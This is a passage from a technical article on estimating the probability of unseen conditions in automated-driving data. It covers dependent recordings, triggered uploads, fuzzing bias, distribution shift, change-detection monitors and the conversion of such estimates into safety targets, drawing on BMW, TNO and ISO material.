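In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) keep every observation and model the dependence instead. They treat the recording as a Markov chain, in which the next observation depends only on the current one. They estimate the stationary missing mass, the chance that an observation at a random moment far in the future belongs to a class absent from the recording. The chance for the very next frame can be much lower, because that frame often repeats the current one.

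They use a "sticky" chain to show how f_1/n fails. At each step the class stays the same with probability 1 − p, and with probability p the chain draws a class again from a fixed distribution. With a million equally probable classes, p = 0.1 and 10,000 observations, the chain makes about 1,000 draws, so about 99.9% of the probability is missing. But a class can be a singleton only if its draw lasts a single step, which happens one time in ten, so there are about 100 singletons and the estimate is 100/10,000, or 1%.

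In a sticky chain, f_1/n is roughly p² times the missing mass, because only a fraction p of the observations are new draws and only a fraction p of those draws last one step. Pananjady and colleagues prove that when p is at most 1/4 and the classes far outnumber the observations, the error is at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 1/16, no matter how large n is.

Other kinds of dependence don't make f_1/n unreliable. Suppose a car alternates between highway and town, and each observation is an independent draw from the classes of that road type. Each observation reveals the road type of the next, but a rare class is not especially likely to return soon after it appears. If the two road types have no classes in common, f_1/n is the average of two valid Good–Turing estimates. Earlier papers found conditions under which f_1/n works for Markov chains, but Pananjady and colleagues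 call those conditions restrictive.

Their estimator, WingIt, extends the leave-one-out argument. For each observation, it removes all observations fewer than w steps away, then checks whether its class appears in the rest. The estimate is the share of observations whose class is missing from the rest. With w = 1, this is the Good–Turing estimator.

Suppose twelve frames show, in order, an empty road three times, a tram three times, an empty road twice, a cyclist three times and an empty road once. No condition appears exactly once, so f_1/n is zero. With w = 3, all the tram and cyclist frames count as new, and the estimate is 6/12. With w = 2, only the middle tram frame and the middle cyclist frame count as new, and the estimate is 2/12. With w = 12, no frames remain for comparison, and the estimate is 100%. The window must therefore be longer than a typical situation lasts but short compared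 with the recording.

The right length depends on the mixing time T. This is the number of steps after which, from any starting class, the probability of any event is within 0.25 of its long-run value. With a window of about T × ln(n/T), the mean squared error is at most a constant times

(T/n) × ln(n/T).

Every estimator has a worst-case error of at least a smaller constant times T/n, so WingIt is optimal apart from the logarithm. The number of classes does not appear in either bound. n dependent observations are about as informative as n/T independent ones. For the blind-spot mass, which is the total probability of all classes that occur fewer than τ times, the bound on the mean squared error is τ times as large.

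If the traffic around the StreetWise cars took a minute to mix, T would be about 23 observations and the effective sample size about 1,000. The window would be about 160 observations, or seven minutes. With a constant of one, the bound would allow a typical error of 8 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the missing mass is near 1%. The actual error is probably far smaller, as it is for independent data, but the theorem doesn't show this.

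The developer also has to know T, because the theorem requires a window chosen without looking at the data. Pananjady and colleagues tested a rule for choosing the window from the data, but only by experiment. A minute may not be the right scale, either. If the car will also drive in winter, a recording made on dry days would need months to reach the long-run mix of conditions. When n is smaller than T, every estimator has a large worst-case error.

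### Triggered uploads

Customers' cars encounter far more situations than they can store, so developers often collect only events that meet a trigger, such as hard braking or disagreement between two sensors. These events may be independent of one another and still differ greatly from ordinary driving. Lee and Böhme similarly caution that, for training data in general, sample coverage has its usual meaning only if the data are a random sample.

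If the upload probabilities are known, the developer can correct for them. Let the fleet meet N situations and upload each one with a known probability s. The weighted estimate of the missing mass is

(sum of 1/s over the uploaded singletons)/N.

A class of probability p is a singleton among the uploads with probability Nps(1 − ps)^(N−1). Multiplying by 1/s and dividing by N gives p(1 − ps)^(N−1), the class's probability times the chance that it is absent from the uploads of the other N − 1 situations. Summing this over all classes gives the expected missing mass, with the same slight upward bias as f_1/n.

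Suppose a fleet meets a million situations. It uploads all 1,000 cases of hard braking and a random one in a thousand of the rest, about 2,000 uploads in total. The braking events include 40 singletons, and the random uploads include 10. The unweighted estimate is 50/2,000 = 2.5%, and the weighted estimate is (40 × 1 + 10 × 1,000)/1,000,000 = 1.0%. Nearly all of the weighted estimate comes from the ten singletons in the random uploads, so its typical error is at least a third of its value.

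Without the random uploads, the braking singletons would contribute 40/1,000,000, or 0.004%, and the formula would add nothing for the other 99.9% of situations. A class with s = 0 never produces an upload, so there is no observation to weight, even though its whole probability belongs to the missing mass. Adding a small random sample to the triggered uploads avoids this, provided the cars can recognise and record the situations.

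The problem is worst when the trigger depends on the system under test. If a car uploads scenes in which its software is uncertain, it will not upload a scene that the software confidently misreads. StreetWise used no trigger, but it has gaps of this kind too. Celin's drivers had all held a licence for more than five years and drove more than 5,000 km a year, so no weighting of their data can show what happens around a novice driver.

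The same correction works for a campaign that seeks rare conditions, provided it follows a fixed plan. Suppose a team makes half of its 2,000 observations in snow, although snow accounts for only 2% of ordinary driving, and treats snowy and dry scenes as different classes. With 30 singletons in snow and 10 in dry weather, f_1/n is 2.0%. Weighting the two halves by their real shares gives 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.04%, so the unweighted figure would overestimate the missing mass for ordinary driving.

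### When discoveries change the sampling

Fixed weights no longer work if each discovery influences where the team looks next. Software testers have measured the effect in fuzzing, in which one program automatically generates inputs and runs another program on them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as the discovery of species. Each input is an observation, and the path it takes through the code can serve as its class. The Good–Turing formula then estimates the discovery probability, the chance that the next input does something new. The discovery probability is an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug, because many new paths are harmless. In one campaign, the estimate was 7 in a million after twelve hours and 0.8 in a million after a day.

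The method suits a blackbox fuzzer, which keeps mutating the same starting inputs. The more popular greybox fuzzers add every input that reaches new code to the starting set and mutate it too. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that this changes the distribution of inputs during the campaign and increases the probability of finding a particular bug. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

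For example, a team collecting driving data might record 9,000 observations in a familiar town, where every class recurs, and then 1,000 in a new town, where 100 classes appear once. The pooled estimate f_1/n is 100/10,000 = 1%. This is too low because the team will record next in the new town, where about 10% of observations are of new classes.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) measured the size of this effect by adding a calculation of the true discovery probability to the greybox fuzzer LibFuzzer. Estimates from blackbox estimators such as Good–Turing and Laplace were systematically and substantially lower than the true probability. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell to the permitted risk might have needed a campaign "orders of magnitude longer" for the true risk to fall that far.

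The estimates themselves need not have been wrong by orders of magnitude. Liyanage reports that the discovery probability fell roughly as a power of the number of inputs, n. If it falls as n^(−0.5), an estimate ten times too low makes the engineer stop after a hundredth of the necessary inputs. If it falls more slowly, the same error makes the engineer stop after an even smaller fraction.

Böhme and colleagues proposed two families of corrected estimators, "reset" and "mean local". The mean local version of Good–Turing almost never underestimated the true discovery probability and had the lowest variance. Liyanage describes these corrections as engineering based on intuition, without a full statistical justification. But the same work includes a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign continues, under assumptions Liyanage considers realistic.

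Liyanage and colleagues later developed a correction for forecasts. They take a stretch of the campaign, shuffle its order and estimate the discovery rate from the shuffled data. Shuffling leaves the total count of each code element unchanged but makes the stretch resemble sampling from one average distribution. They repeat this for many stretches and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of time. The stretches are long, and one example runs from about the 630th sampling unit to the 10,000th.

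Liyanage and colleagues compared the forecasts with the real, unshuffled continuation of thirty week-long campaigns for each of five programs, so Eriksson's warning about shuffled data does not apply here. For four of the programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard ecological method that uses Chao2. The improvement in predicting how long a campaign would take to reach a target rate was clear for only three programs.

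Dependence can also make an estimate too high. One input that enters an unexplored function may reach fifty new code elements, which would count as fifty discoveries if each element were counted separately. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that ignoring such links considerably inflates estimates of the residual risk. Similarly, a drive through a tunnel may contain twenty patterns that appear in no other drive. A developer who wants to estimate the chance of anything new in the next drive should therefore count the drives that contain such patterns, rather than the patterns themselves.

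The fuzzing corrections estimate what the fuzzer's next input will find. A driving team that sends its cars to look for rare conditions can use these corrections to decide when the search is no longer productive. To estimate how often customers will meet a missing condition, the team still needs a random sample of customers' driving, or known probabilities that relate its search to that driving.

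## When conditions change after the data are collected

The StreetWise estimate of 0.70% applies to the recorded driving, which was on one route, by day and in dry weather. A safety claim is about the driving customers will do, perhaps years later and somewhere else. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) call these the "observed" and "target" distributions. They point out that one earlier catalogue of difficult situations lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the automated systems that BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. For such a system, the crowded patterns mostly missing from the StreetWise data would be normal.

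### How far the missing mass can rise

Let p_i be the probability of class i during collection and q_i its probability in use. The missing mass at collection is the sum of p_i over the classes absent from the dataset, and the missing mass in use is the sum of q_i over the same classes. The difference between them is

the sum of (q_i − p_i) over the absent classes.

This cannot exceed the sum of q_i − p_i over all the classes that have become more probable, whether absent or not. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the increases and the decreases have the same total, and each is half the sum of |q_i − p_i| over all classes. Statisticians call this half-sum the total variation distance between the two distributions. Therefore

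missing mass in use ≤ missing mass at collection + total variation distance.

The inequality holds for every dataset, so it also applies to upper confidence limits. If the total variation distance is at most 2%, the distribution-free StreetWise limit of 3.7% becomes 5.7%.

Suppose that 2% of situations in use are of kinds that did not occur at all when the team collected its data, and that the other 98% follow the old distribution. The missing mass in use is then about

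0.98 × 0.70% + 2% = 2.69%,

and the inequality gives 2.70%. Further recording under the old conditions could reduce the 0.69%, but it would never bring the total below 2%.

A developer cannot estimate the total variation distance from the collected data, because the data depend only on the p_i. The StreetWise recordings, and anything calculated from them, are the same whether next year's customers drive in the same dry daylight or spend half their time in snow. Pal and colleagues recommend using their blind-spot mass together with methods for detecting shifts. Those methods need a sample of observations from deployment, whereas a developer can calculate the blind-spot mass beforehand. But the result applies to deployment only if the system will meet the distribution that produced the data, which Pal and colleagues assume when they treat observations as i.i.d.

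The distance also depends on the classes. Merging classes can reduce the distance but never increase it, because increases and decreases within a merged class cancel. For example, fog may change every camera image but leave the arrangement of vehicles around a car unchanged, so that the distance between the two distributions of Celin's patterns is zero. Schmidt and colleagues call this a co-variate corner case, in which the whole sensor reading is unfamiliar but its content is familiar. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the classes distinguish the conditions that affect the system.

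### Three kinds of change

The same total variation distance can have very different effects on the missing mass, depending on which classes change:

| Change after collection | Total variation distance | Missing mass in use |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of driving moves from some known patterns to other known patterns | 20% | 0.70% |
| Every absent pattern becomes three times as common | 1.4% | 2.1% |
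| 2% of situations belong to classes that did not exist before | 2% | 2.7% |

If the frequencies of known classes change but their total stays the same, the missing mass doesn't change. The inequality would allow it to rise to 20.7%, which is far too pessimistic in this case. The system may still perform worse. If one of the 163 singletons becomes 5% of all driving, a model trained on a single example of it will encounter it often. The blind-spot mass for τ = 2 would rise by about 5 percentage points, even though no new class has appeared.

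Classes missing from the training data can become more common even if they all existed when the data were collected. Heavier traffic would have this effect for StreetWise, since 920 of the 1,894 absent patterns have six vehicles around the car. If the developer can argue that no class becomes more than c times as probable, the missing mass in use is at most c times the missing mass at collection. For very small targets, this bound is more useful than the total variation inequality. If c is 3, a missing mass of one in a million rises to at most three in a million, whereas a total variation distance of just 0.1% would raise the bound to about a thousand in a million.

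No such factor exists for classes that first appear after collection, because their old probability was zero. Electric scooters were once such a class, and a new type of junction would be another. Celin's assumption that classes don't change excludes these cases.

A single appearance of an unfamiliar class does not show whether conditions have changed, because the old estimate predicts about seven such observations in every thousand. Repeated appearances of the same class are more informative. Suppose a class is absent from the 23,412 StreetWise observations and then occurs five times in the next 1,000. If the observations were independent and conditions had not changed, the chance that all five of its occurrences would fall in the last 1,000 would be about one in nine million. The class has almost certainly become more common, though the counts don't show whether it is new or was previously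 very rare.

### Estimates that need more assumptions or data

If only the mix of known factors such as season or region changes, the developer can reweight the estimate, as in the example of the team that made half of its observations in snow. Reweighting lowered the estimate in that example, but it raises the estimate if the recordings underrepresent a season with many singletons. Reweighting assumes that next winter will resemble the recorded one. It also requires some observations for every season or region. If 10% of customers' driving is in rain and the classes distinguish wet from dry scenes, StreetWise provides no information about that 10%, and the 0.70% applies only to the rest. The missing mass in use would then be about 10.6%. If the classes did not distinguish wet from dry scenes, it could be anywhere from 0.6% to 10.6%.

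If conditions change gradually, the developer can assume a limit on how fast they change. If the total variation distance between one month and the next is at most 0.1%, the distance after k months is at most k times 0.1%, because the distance between two distributions cannot exceed the sum of the steps between them. The StreetWise estimate would then rise to at most 1.9% after a year and 4.3% after three years. The developer has to base the 0.1% on knowledge of traffic, or on earlier changes that they expect to be typical. This limit would not cover a sudden change, such as a new traffic law.

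Old recordings remain useful under drift because adding them to the catalogue can reduce the missing mass in use and never increases it. But if the developer estimates that mass by dividing the number of singletons by the total number of observations, the result is an average over conditions that may no longer exist. A better estimate is the fraction of last month's observations that belong to classes found nowhere else in the catalogue.

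A developer who wants to enter a new town can use recordings from several other towns to estimate how often unfamiliar classes will appear there. For each recorded town, the developer calculates the share of observations whose class occurs in none of the other recorded towns. Suppose the shares for five towns are 0.6%, 0.9%, 1.1%, 1.4% and 4.0%. Their average, 1.6%, is a rough prediction for a sixth town. If all six towns are randomly selected from the same region and have recordings of equal length, the chance that the sixth town's share exceeds 4.0% is at most one in six, because each town is equally likely to have the highest share. With 19 recorded towns, the chance that the next town exceeds the highest recorded share would be at most 5%. This argument doesn't work for predicting next year from past years, because next year is not a random draw from the years already recorded.

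### Testing predictions on later recordings

A developer can check how well the estimate holds up when conditions change by calculating it from earlier recordings and comparing it with the share of later observations that belong to new classes. For StreetWise, the estimate predicts about seven observations with new patterns per thousand. If 20 of 1,000 observations from the following winter had patterns not among the 616 in the dataset, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. With independent observations and an unchanged missing mass of 0.70%, 20 or more would occur in about one in 25,000 such tests.

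To detect a change in conditions, the hold-out must come from a different time or place than the rest of the data. When a developer sets aside observations at random, both parts come from the same mixture of conditions, so the test succeeds however much the conditions changed during the recording. Suppose a team records as much in winter as in summer, and 10% of its winter observations belong to a few snow classes that recur many times. A random hold-out contains almost no new classes, because the snow classes are in both parts. If the team builds its catalogue from the summer data and tests it on the winter data, at least 10% of the winter observations belong to new classes. By the inequality, that share minus the summer missing mass is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the seasons, apart from sampling error. The distance can be larger because changes among known classes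 don't affect the bound.

Chakraborty, Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind on cancer data in *Using somatic variant richness to mine signals from rare variants* (2019). They used one collection of tumours to predict which genes would show new mutations in another. The first, The Cancer Genome Atlas, has 10,295 tumours and about 1.8 million distinct mutations, of which about 92% occur in only one tumour. The second, MSK-IMPACT, has 9,593 tumours, tested for mutations in 410 genes related to cancer. The two collections also have different mixes of patients. For example, MSK-IMPACT has 463 pancreatic tumours and the Atlas has 176.

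For the main test, Chakraborty and colleagues left out tumours with unusually many mutations, which left 6,696 in the Atlas and 7,254 in MSK-IMPACT. They converted the expected number of new mutations in the next tumour, from the feature version of Good–Turing, into the probability of at least one with the formula

1 − e^(−f_1/(m + 1)),

where m is the number of tumours. The gene KRAS has 24 singletons, which gives a probability of 0.36%. They also used a smoothed Good–Toulmin formula to predict how many new mutations of each gene the second collection would contain.

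In most cancer types, over 60% of the mutations in an MSK-IMPACT tumour were new, meaning absent from the Atlas. Chakraborty and colleagues compared predictions with results gene by gene, using a concordance coefficient that equals 1 if every prediction is exactly right. The coefficient was 0.93 for the probabilities and 0.92 for the numbers of new mutations, and they call the estimates "remarkably accurate".

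The coefficients show that the method separates genes with many new mutations from genes with few, but they are weaker evidence that the overall level is right. If every prediction were 30% too high, and the standard deviation of the true values across genes equaled their mean, the coefficient would still be about 0.94. A developer who needs one total for all conditions should therefore compare the totals directly.

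Chakraborty and colleagues also made separate predictions for groups of tumours with characteristic causes, such as smoking or ultraviolet light. These were generally accurate, but the method predicted too many mutations for tumours with defects in the gene POLE, a group with only 69 tumours in the Atlas and 78 in MSK-IMPACT. The results are encouraging for predictions across a change of hospital, patients and laboratory method. They are less relevant to changes on the road, because both collections have the same set of possible mutations in each gene, so no new classes could come into existence.

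### Monitoring the discovery rate

Once the cars are in use, the developer can freeze the catalogue and track the share of recent observations that belong to classes outside it. This discovery rate should stay near the estimated missing mass if conditions don't change. If the developer keeps adding new classes to the catalogue, the rate will fall even under stable conditions and should be compared with a Good–Toulmin forecast instead. Both comparisons require a random sample of customers' driving.

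A monitor that reacts to every small rise will often raise false alarms, and a more cautious one will detect real changes later. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, worked out the best possible compromise for independent observations. Let γ be the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. In the limit of large γ, the shortest achievable delay after a change is about

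ln γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell the new distribution from the old. If the monitor records only whether each observation is new, and the discovery rate changes from p to q,

D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This gives the following approximate delays:

| Discovery rate before | Discovery rate after | Observations per false alarm | Delay in observations |
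|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70% | 2.7% | 1 million | 830 |
| 0.70% | 1.0% | 1 million | 24,000 |
| 0.70% | 0.80% | 1 million | 200,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 billion | 54 million |

At the StreetWise rate of one observation every 2.6 seconds, 830 observations take about 36 minutes and 200,000 take about 145 hours. Successive scenes resemble each other, so real delays would be longer. A large fleet collects observations quickly, but its customers still meet about 22 unfamiliar situations in the first row, and about 107 in the last, before the alarm goes off.

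Recording only "new" or "familiar" also discards information. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing observations to a simpler score can lower D and so lengthen the delay. In the extreme case, a change that affects only known classes doesn't change the discovery rate, so this monitor will never detect it.

The formula for D requires p and q, which the developer doesn't know. Conformal test martingales don't require either. As *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, they test whether a sequence is exchangeable, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable, and are meant to raise a warning as soon as there is enough evidence that it isn't. Independent observations from one unchanging distribution are always exchangeable.

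The monitor gives each observation a score, such as its distance from typical traffic, and ranks the newest score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the sequence is exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the next rank will be unusually high or low. The odds are fair, so if nothing has changed, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, by a 1939 result known as Ville's inequality. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces this use of betting to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 2003.

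The older detectors can be very slow to raise an alarm, because their capital may shrink during a long stable period and must recover first. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, so a monitor that has run for two years without an alarm might need years more to detect a change. They solve this by starting a new bet at every observation and combining the results. In a simulation in which the average score rose by 1.2 standard deviations, their method was up to about 350 times faster than the older one.

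A change soon after monitoring starts causes a different problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that observations from before the change then become a negligible share of the data, and the monitor adapts to the new conditions. A developer should therefore start the sequence with the original recordings rather than the first day of customer use.

The alarms also depend on exchangeability, which driving data can violate. A car that follows the same truck for five minutes produces a long run of similar scores, which can raise an alarm even though traffic conditions have not changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines another case, where the scores come from a model that keeps adapting to the data it monitors.

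### Testing whether one observation is new

Counting discoveries requires software that can tell when a class is new. Often the system has only the sensor readings, and the true class is unknown. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, extend the Good–Turing estimator to this problem. They test the hypothesis that the next observation belongs to a class absent from the first n, using

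(f_1 + 1)/(n + 1).

This value is the Good–Turing estimate recalculated as if the next observation were another singleton in the dataset. The leave-one-out argument still applies, and it requires only exchangeability. The test classifies the next observation as familiar if the value is at or below a chosen level u. Xie and colleagues prove that, for any exchangeable data, the probability that the next observation is both new and classified as familiar is at most u.

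For StreetWise the value is 164/23,413 = 0.70%. At a level of 1%, the test classifies every observation as familiar without using any information about it. The guarantee still holds, because only about 0.70% of observations are new, but the test misses all of them. The guarantee limits misses as a share of all observations, so it does not ensure that the test detects any particular share of the new ones.

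A second version of the test uses the sensor readings to score how closely an observation resembles the classes that occur at least twice. It then replaces f_1 with the number of singletons that score at least as high. An observation that scores higher than every singleton gets the lowest possible value, 1/(n + 1). At a level of 0.1%, the test would classify a StreetWise scene as familiar only if at most 22 of the 163 singletons scored at least as high.

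Xie and colleagues use these tests to improve prediction sets, which are lists of possible classes meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. Standard methods list only known classes, so they fail whenever the class is new. In one example, half of all observations are new, so a set meant to contain the true class 90% of the time does so at most 50% of the time. Their method adds a "joker" to the list, standing for any unseen class, unless the test rules it out. They tried it on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a target of 80%. Their sets reached the target with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled photographs, while the standard sets fell short when there were few.

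The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If 2% of situations come from classes that did not exist at collection, about 2.7% of observations are new, and the first version of the test at the 1% level still classifies them all as familiar. The test would not warn the developer, because its value depends only on f_1 and n from the old recording. Xie and colleagues leave for future work an extension to changing distributions, possibly by reweighting, and a version for observations that arrive one after another.

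## From missing mass to a safety claim

A limit on the missing mass is a limit on how often a car will meet conditions absent from its data. A safety claim is about how often the car will hurt someone. To get from one to the other, the developer multiplies three factors:

harm per hour from absent classes = situations per hour × missing mass × h.

Here h is the probability that an encounter with an absent class causes harm, averaged over the absent classes and weighted by how often each occurs. One bad class can dominate this average. If a tenth of the missing mass belongs to a class in which the car crashes half the time, h is at least 5%, even if the car handles every other absent class perfectly.

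The developer must count situations per hour in the same units as the missing mass. StreetWise has about 1,400 observations an hour, so its missing-mass estimate of 0.70% means about ten observations an hour of patterns absent from the data. Multiplying the 0.70% by a figure of 100 situations an hour instead would underestimate this rate by a factor of 14.

### An illustrative target

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car meets 100 situations an hour and that one in 1,000 encounters with an absent class causes harm. The developer wants absent classes to cause at most 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, or one in ten million hours. The missing mass can then be at most

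10⁻⁷/(100 × 0.001) = 10⁻⁶.

By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million independent hold-out situations with no new class, or 30,000 hours of driving. Other values of h give very different answers:

| Harm probability h | Largest permitted missing mass | Hold-out situations with no new class | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 30 million |
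| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 |

The hours in the last column equal 3h divided by the target rate. The number of situations per hour cancels out, so for a given target the required driving time depends only on h.

A developer could also ignore condition classes and drive until the record supports the target. By the same rule, that takes 30 million hours without a harmful event, the figure in the first row. The hold-out test in the example is 1,000 times shorter only because the developer assumed that 999 out of 1,000 encounters with absent classes are harmless.

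### Evidence about harm in unseen conditions

Frequency counts contain no information about h. The developer could try to measure h by recording what happens whenever the car meets a new class. Showing that h is at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 such encounters without harm. If absent classes make up one in a million situations, the car needs 3 billion situations to have 3,000 such encounters. That again takes 30 million hours, so measuring both factors on the road saves no driving time.

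Evidence from past discoveries is easier to get. For each class in the catalogue, the developer can simulate how a system trained only on recordings from before the class first appeared would have handled that appearance. If such a system handled the first appearances of all 616 StreetWise patterns without harm, the rule of three would give a limit on h of about 0.5%, five times the value in the example. This limit assumes that the patterns still missing resemble those already found. But the missing patterns are rarer on average, and a system that learns from data may handle rarer conditions worse. If the missing mass and h each have a 95% limit, the limit on their product has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%, because either limit may be wrong.

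An unseen class need not be dangerous. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane can stop for a sofa even if it has never recorded one. The developer may use such arguments about the design to defend a low h, but the safety claim then depends on them at least as much as on the hold-out test.

### Known conditions can be the greater danger

A car can pass the hold-out test and still be unsafe, because it can also cause harm in known classes. When absent classes make up one in a million situations, almost all driving happens in known ones. At 100 situations an hour, an average harm probability of one in a billion in the known classes adds 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour, doubling the total in the example.

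A case study from TNO shows how much risk a familiar condition can carry. In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (2023), de Gelder and Op den Camp estimated the crash rate of a simple adaptive cruise control, assuming that the driver never intervenes. They used 63 hours of recordings and three categories of scenario:

| Scenario category | Occurrences per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Standard error |
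|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 0.024 |

The most common category causes the most crashes, even though the recordings contain 1,300 examples of it. De Gelder and Op den Camp consider a rate of 0.151 per hour probably unacceptable. They chose this controller because it is simple and makes the method easy to follow.

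Their method multiplies how often a category occurs by the probability of a crash in it. To estimate the crash probability, they fit a smooth distribution to the recorded speeds, gaps and decelerations, draw new scenarios from it and simulate them. The standard error combines three sources of uncertainty: hourly variation in the number of scenarios, the limited number of recorded scenarios, and the limited number of simulations. For braking vehicles, the shortage of recordings contributed about eleven times as much to the error in the crash probability as the shortage of simulations, so running more simulations would have helped very little.

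A single recording could also change the result. Shortly before the 37th hour, the car, travelling at 27.9 m/s, approached a vehicle travelling at only 11.5 m/s. The estimated risk of approaching slower vehicles then rose noticeably, because most simulated crashes come from such extreme cases. The missing mass for the three categories would not show this gap, because it is a gap in variety within a known category.

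De Gelder and Op den Camp address only gaps of this kind. A category absent from all 63 hours would have an estimated frequency of zero, and its standard error would also be zero because the formula relies on the count varying from hour to hour. They leave missing categories to other methods, citing the coupon collector approach of Hauer and colleagues and the unseen species problem.

Sixty-three hours can establish little about how often such a category occurs. Even for one category chosen in advance, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/63 per hour, or about one occurrence every 21 hours. If 1% of occurrences led to a crash, that limit would allow about 5 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per hour, nearly 5,000 times the illustrative target.

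### BMW's framework for a Level 3 system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, which means the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the system's development and approval, using examples with simplified numbers.

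They split the harm probability into three parts:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. In one example, a vehicle stands partly in the car's lane about once every 50 hours. If the car fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car may fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters.

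Werling and colleagues say that showing a failure probability of one in 2 million takes about 2 million successful trials. Their estimate after n trials without a failure is 1/(n + 2), which is an average under a Bayesian prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely. A 95% upper limit of one in 2 million would take about 6 million trials without a failure. A developer who mixes the two methods could mistake the average for the upper limit, which is about three times as high for the same number of trials.

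Even 2 million trials are impractical, so the design uses camera, radar and lidar separately and brakes if at least two detect the obstacle. Suppose the three sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that at least two fail together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the system only as a whole would take about 100 times as many trials to reach the same figure.

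An unseen condition can undermine this saving. If one encounter in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar object that all three sensors miss, the failure probability is at least 10⁻⁴, about nine times the calculated value. A series of 1,000 trials would have a 90% chance of including no such object. Werling and colleagues warn of shared causes of failure, such as stationary objects that are hard for both radar and lidar to separate from the background, and they model the shared causes they have identified.

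Their search for hazards starts with only the conditions that change the consequences of a mistake, a shorter list than the one needed to predict sensor errors. Rain may make late braking more likely, but they leave it for the later performance analysis. The shorter list gives engineers fewer combinations to check for missing hazards.

Some rare hazards need no special response. In another example, a tree falls onto a German motorway once every five years. Werling and colleagues estimate that it would fall into the gap in front of a particular car about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. They assume the car does nothing and always collides, and that one collision in ten causes severe injury. This gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is small enough to accept. The calculation is possible because someone thought of falling trees and could estimate how often they fall.

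Werling and colleagues write that they know of no approach that can claim to cover every unforeseen hazard. They combine systematic searches by experts with data from existing cars, and add up the risks of the identified scenarios. After release, BMW monitors its customers' cars for unexpected behaviour. If emergency stops cluster on a stretch of road, for example, it can switch the system off there. Monitoring limits how long a missed hazard can cause harm, but it doesn't protect the first customers who encounter one.

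Restricting the conditions in which the system operates also reduces the missing mass. In the framework's example, a traffic-jam system does not operate in rain or at construction sites, so conditions that occur only there add nothing to its missing mass, provided the car recognises these situations and hands over control in time.

### What the ISO standards ask for

The current edition of ISO 21448 defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". The criterion may be qualitative or numerical, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour. One example is an acceptable accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics. A developer can use a missing-mass limit as evidence about unknown scenarios, but has to convert it to the units of the chosen criterion.

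The edition it replaced, published by ISO (2019), described the statistical task more directly. When engineers search for unknown triggering events, the target should come with statistical confidence that the data support the claim of no unreasonable risk. It also let developers account for how often an event leads to harm. Unintended braking, for instance, causes a rear-end collision only if another vehicle is following. If a vehicle is following a tenth of the time, the permitted rate of unintended braking rises tenfold.

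Besides a low average, the 2019 edition required that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. Its example was a structure that always makes the car brake excessively. Someone who drives past that structure every day faces a high risk, even if the fleet as a whole rarely encounters it. A missing-mass calculation cannot detect this problem because it averages over all driving. DGITM (2023), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport, similarly recommends supplementing the frequency-weighted safety level with analyses of specific scenarios.

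Other ISO documents cover parts of the same problem. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard on scenario-based testing, has informative annexes on random testing for unknown critical scenarios and on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. They find no adequate method for this in ISO 21448 either, at least for Level 3 systems, so they developed their own.

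### Estimating the failure probability directly

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that even testing a car in every scenario on a list leaves the remaining risk unknown. Such coverage doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs or how often the car would fail in similar ones. They propose estimating θ, the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its future driving. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event of interest.

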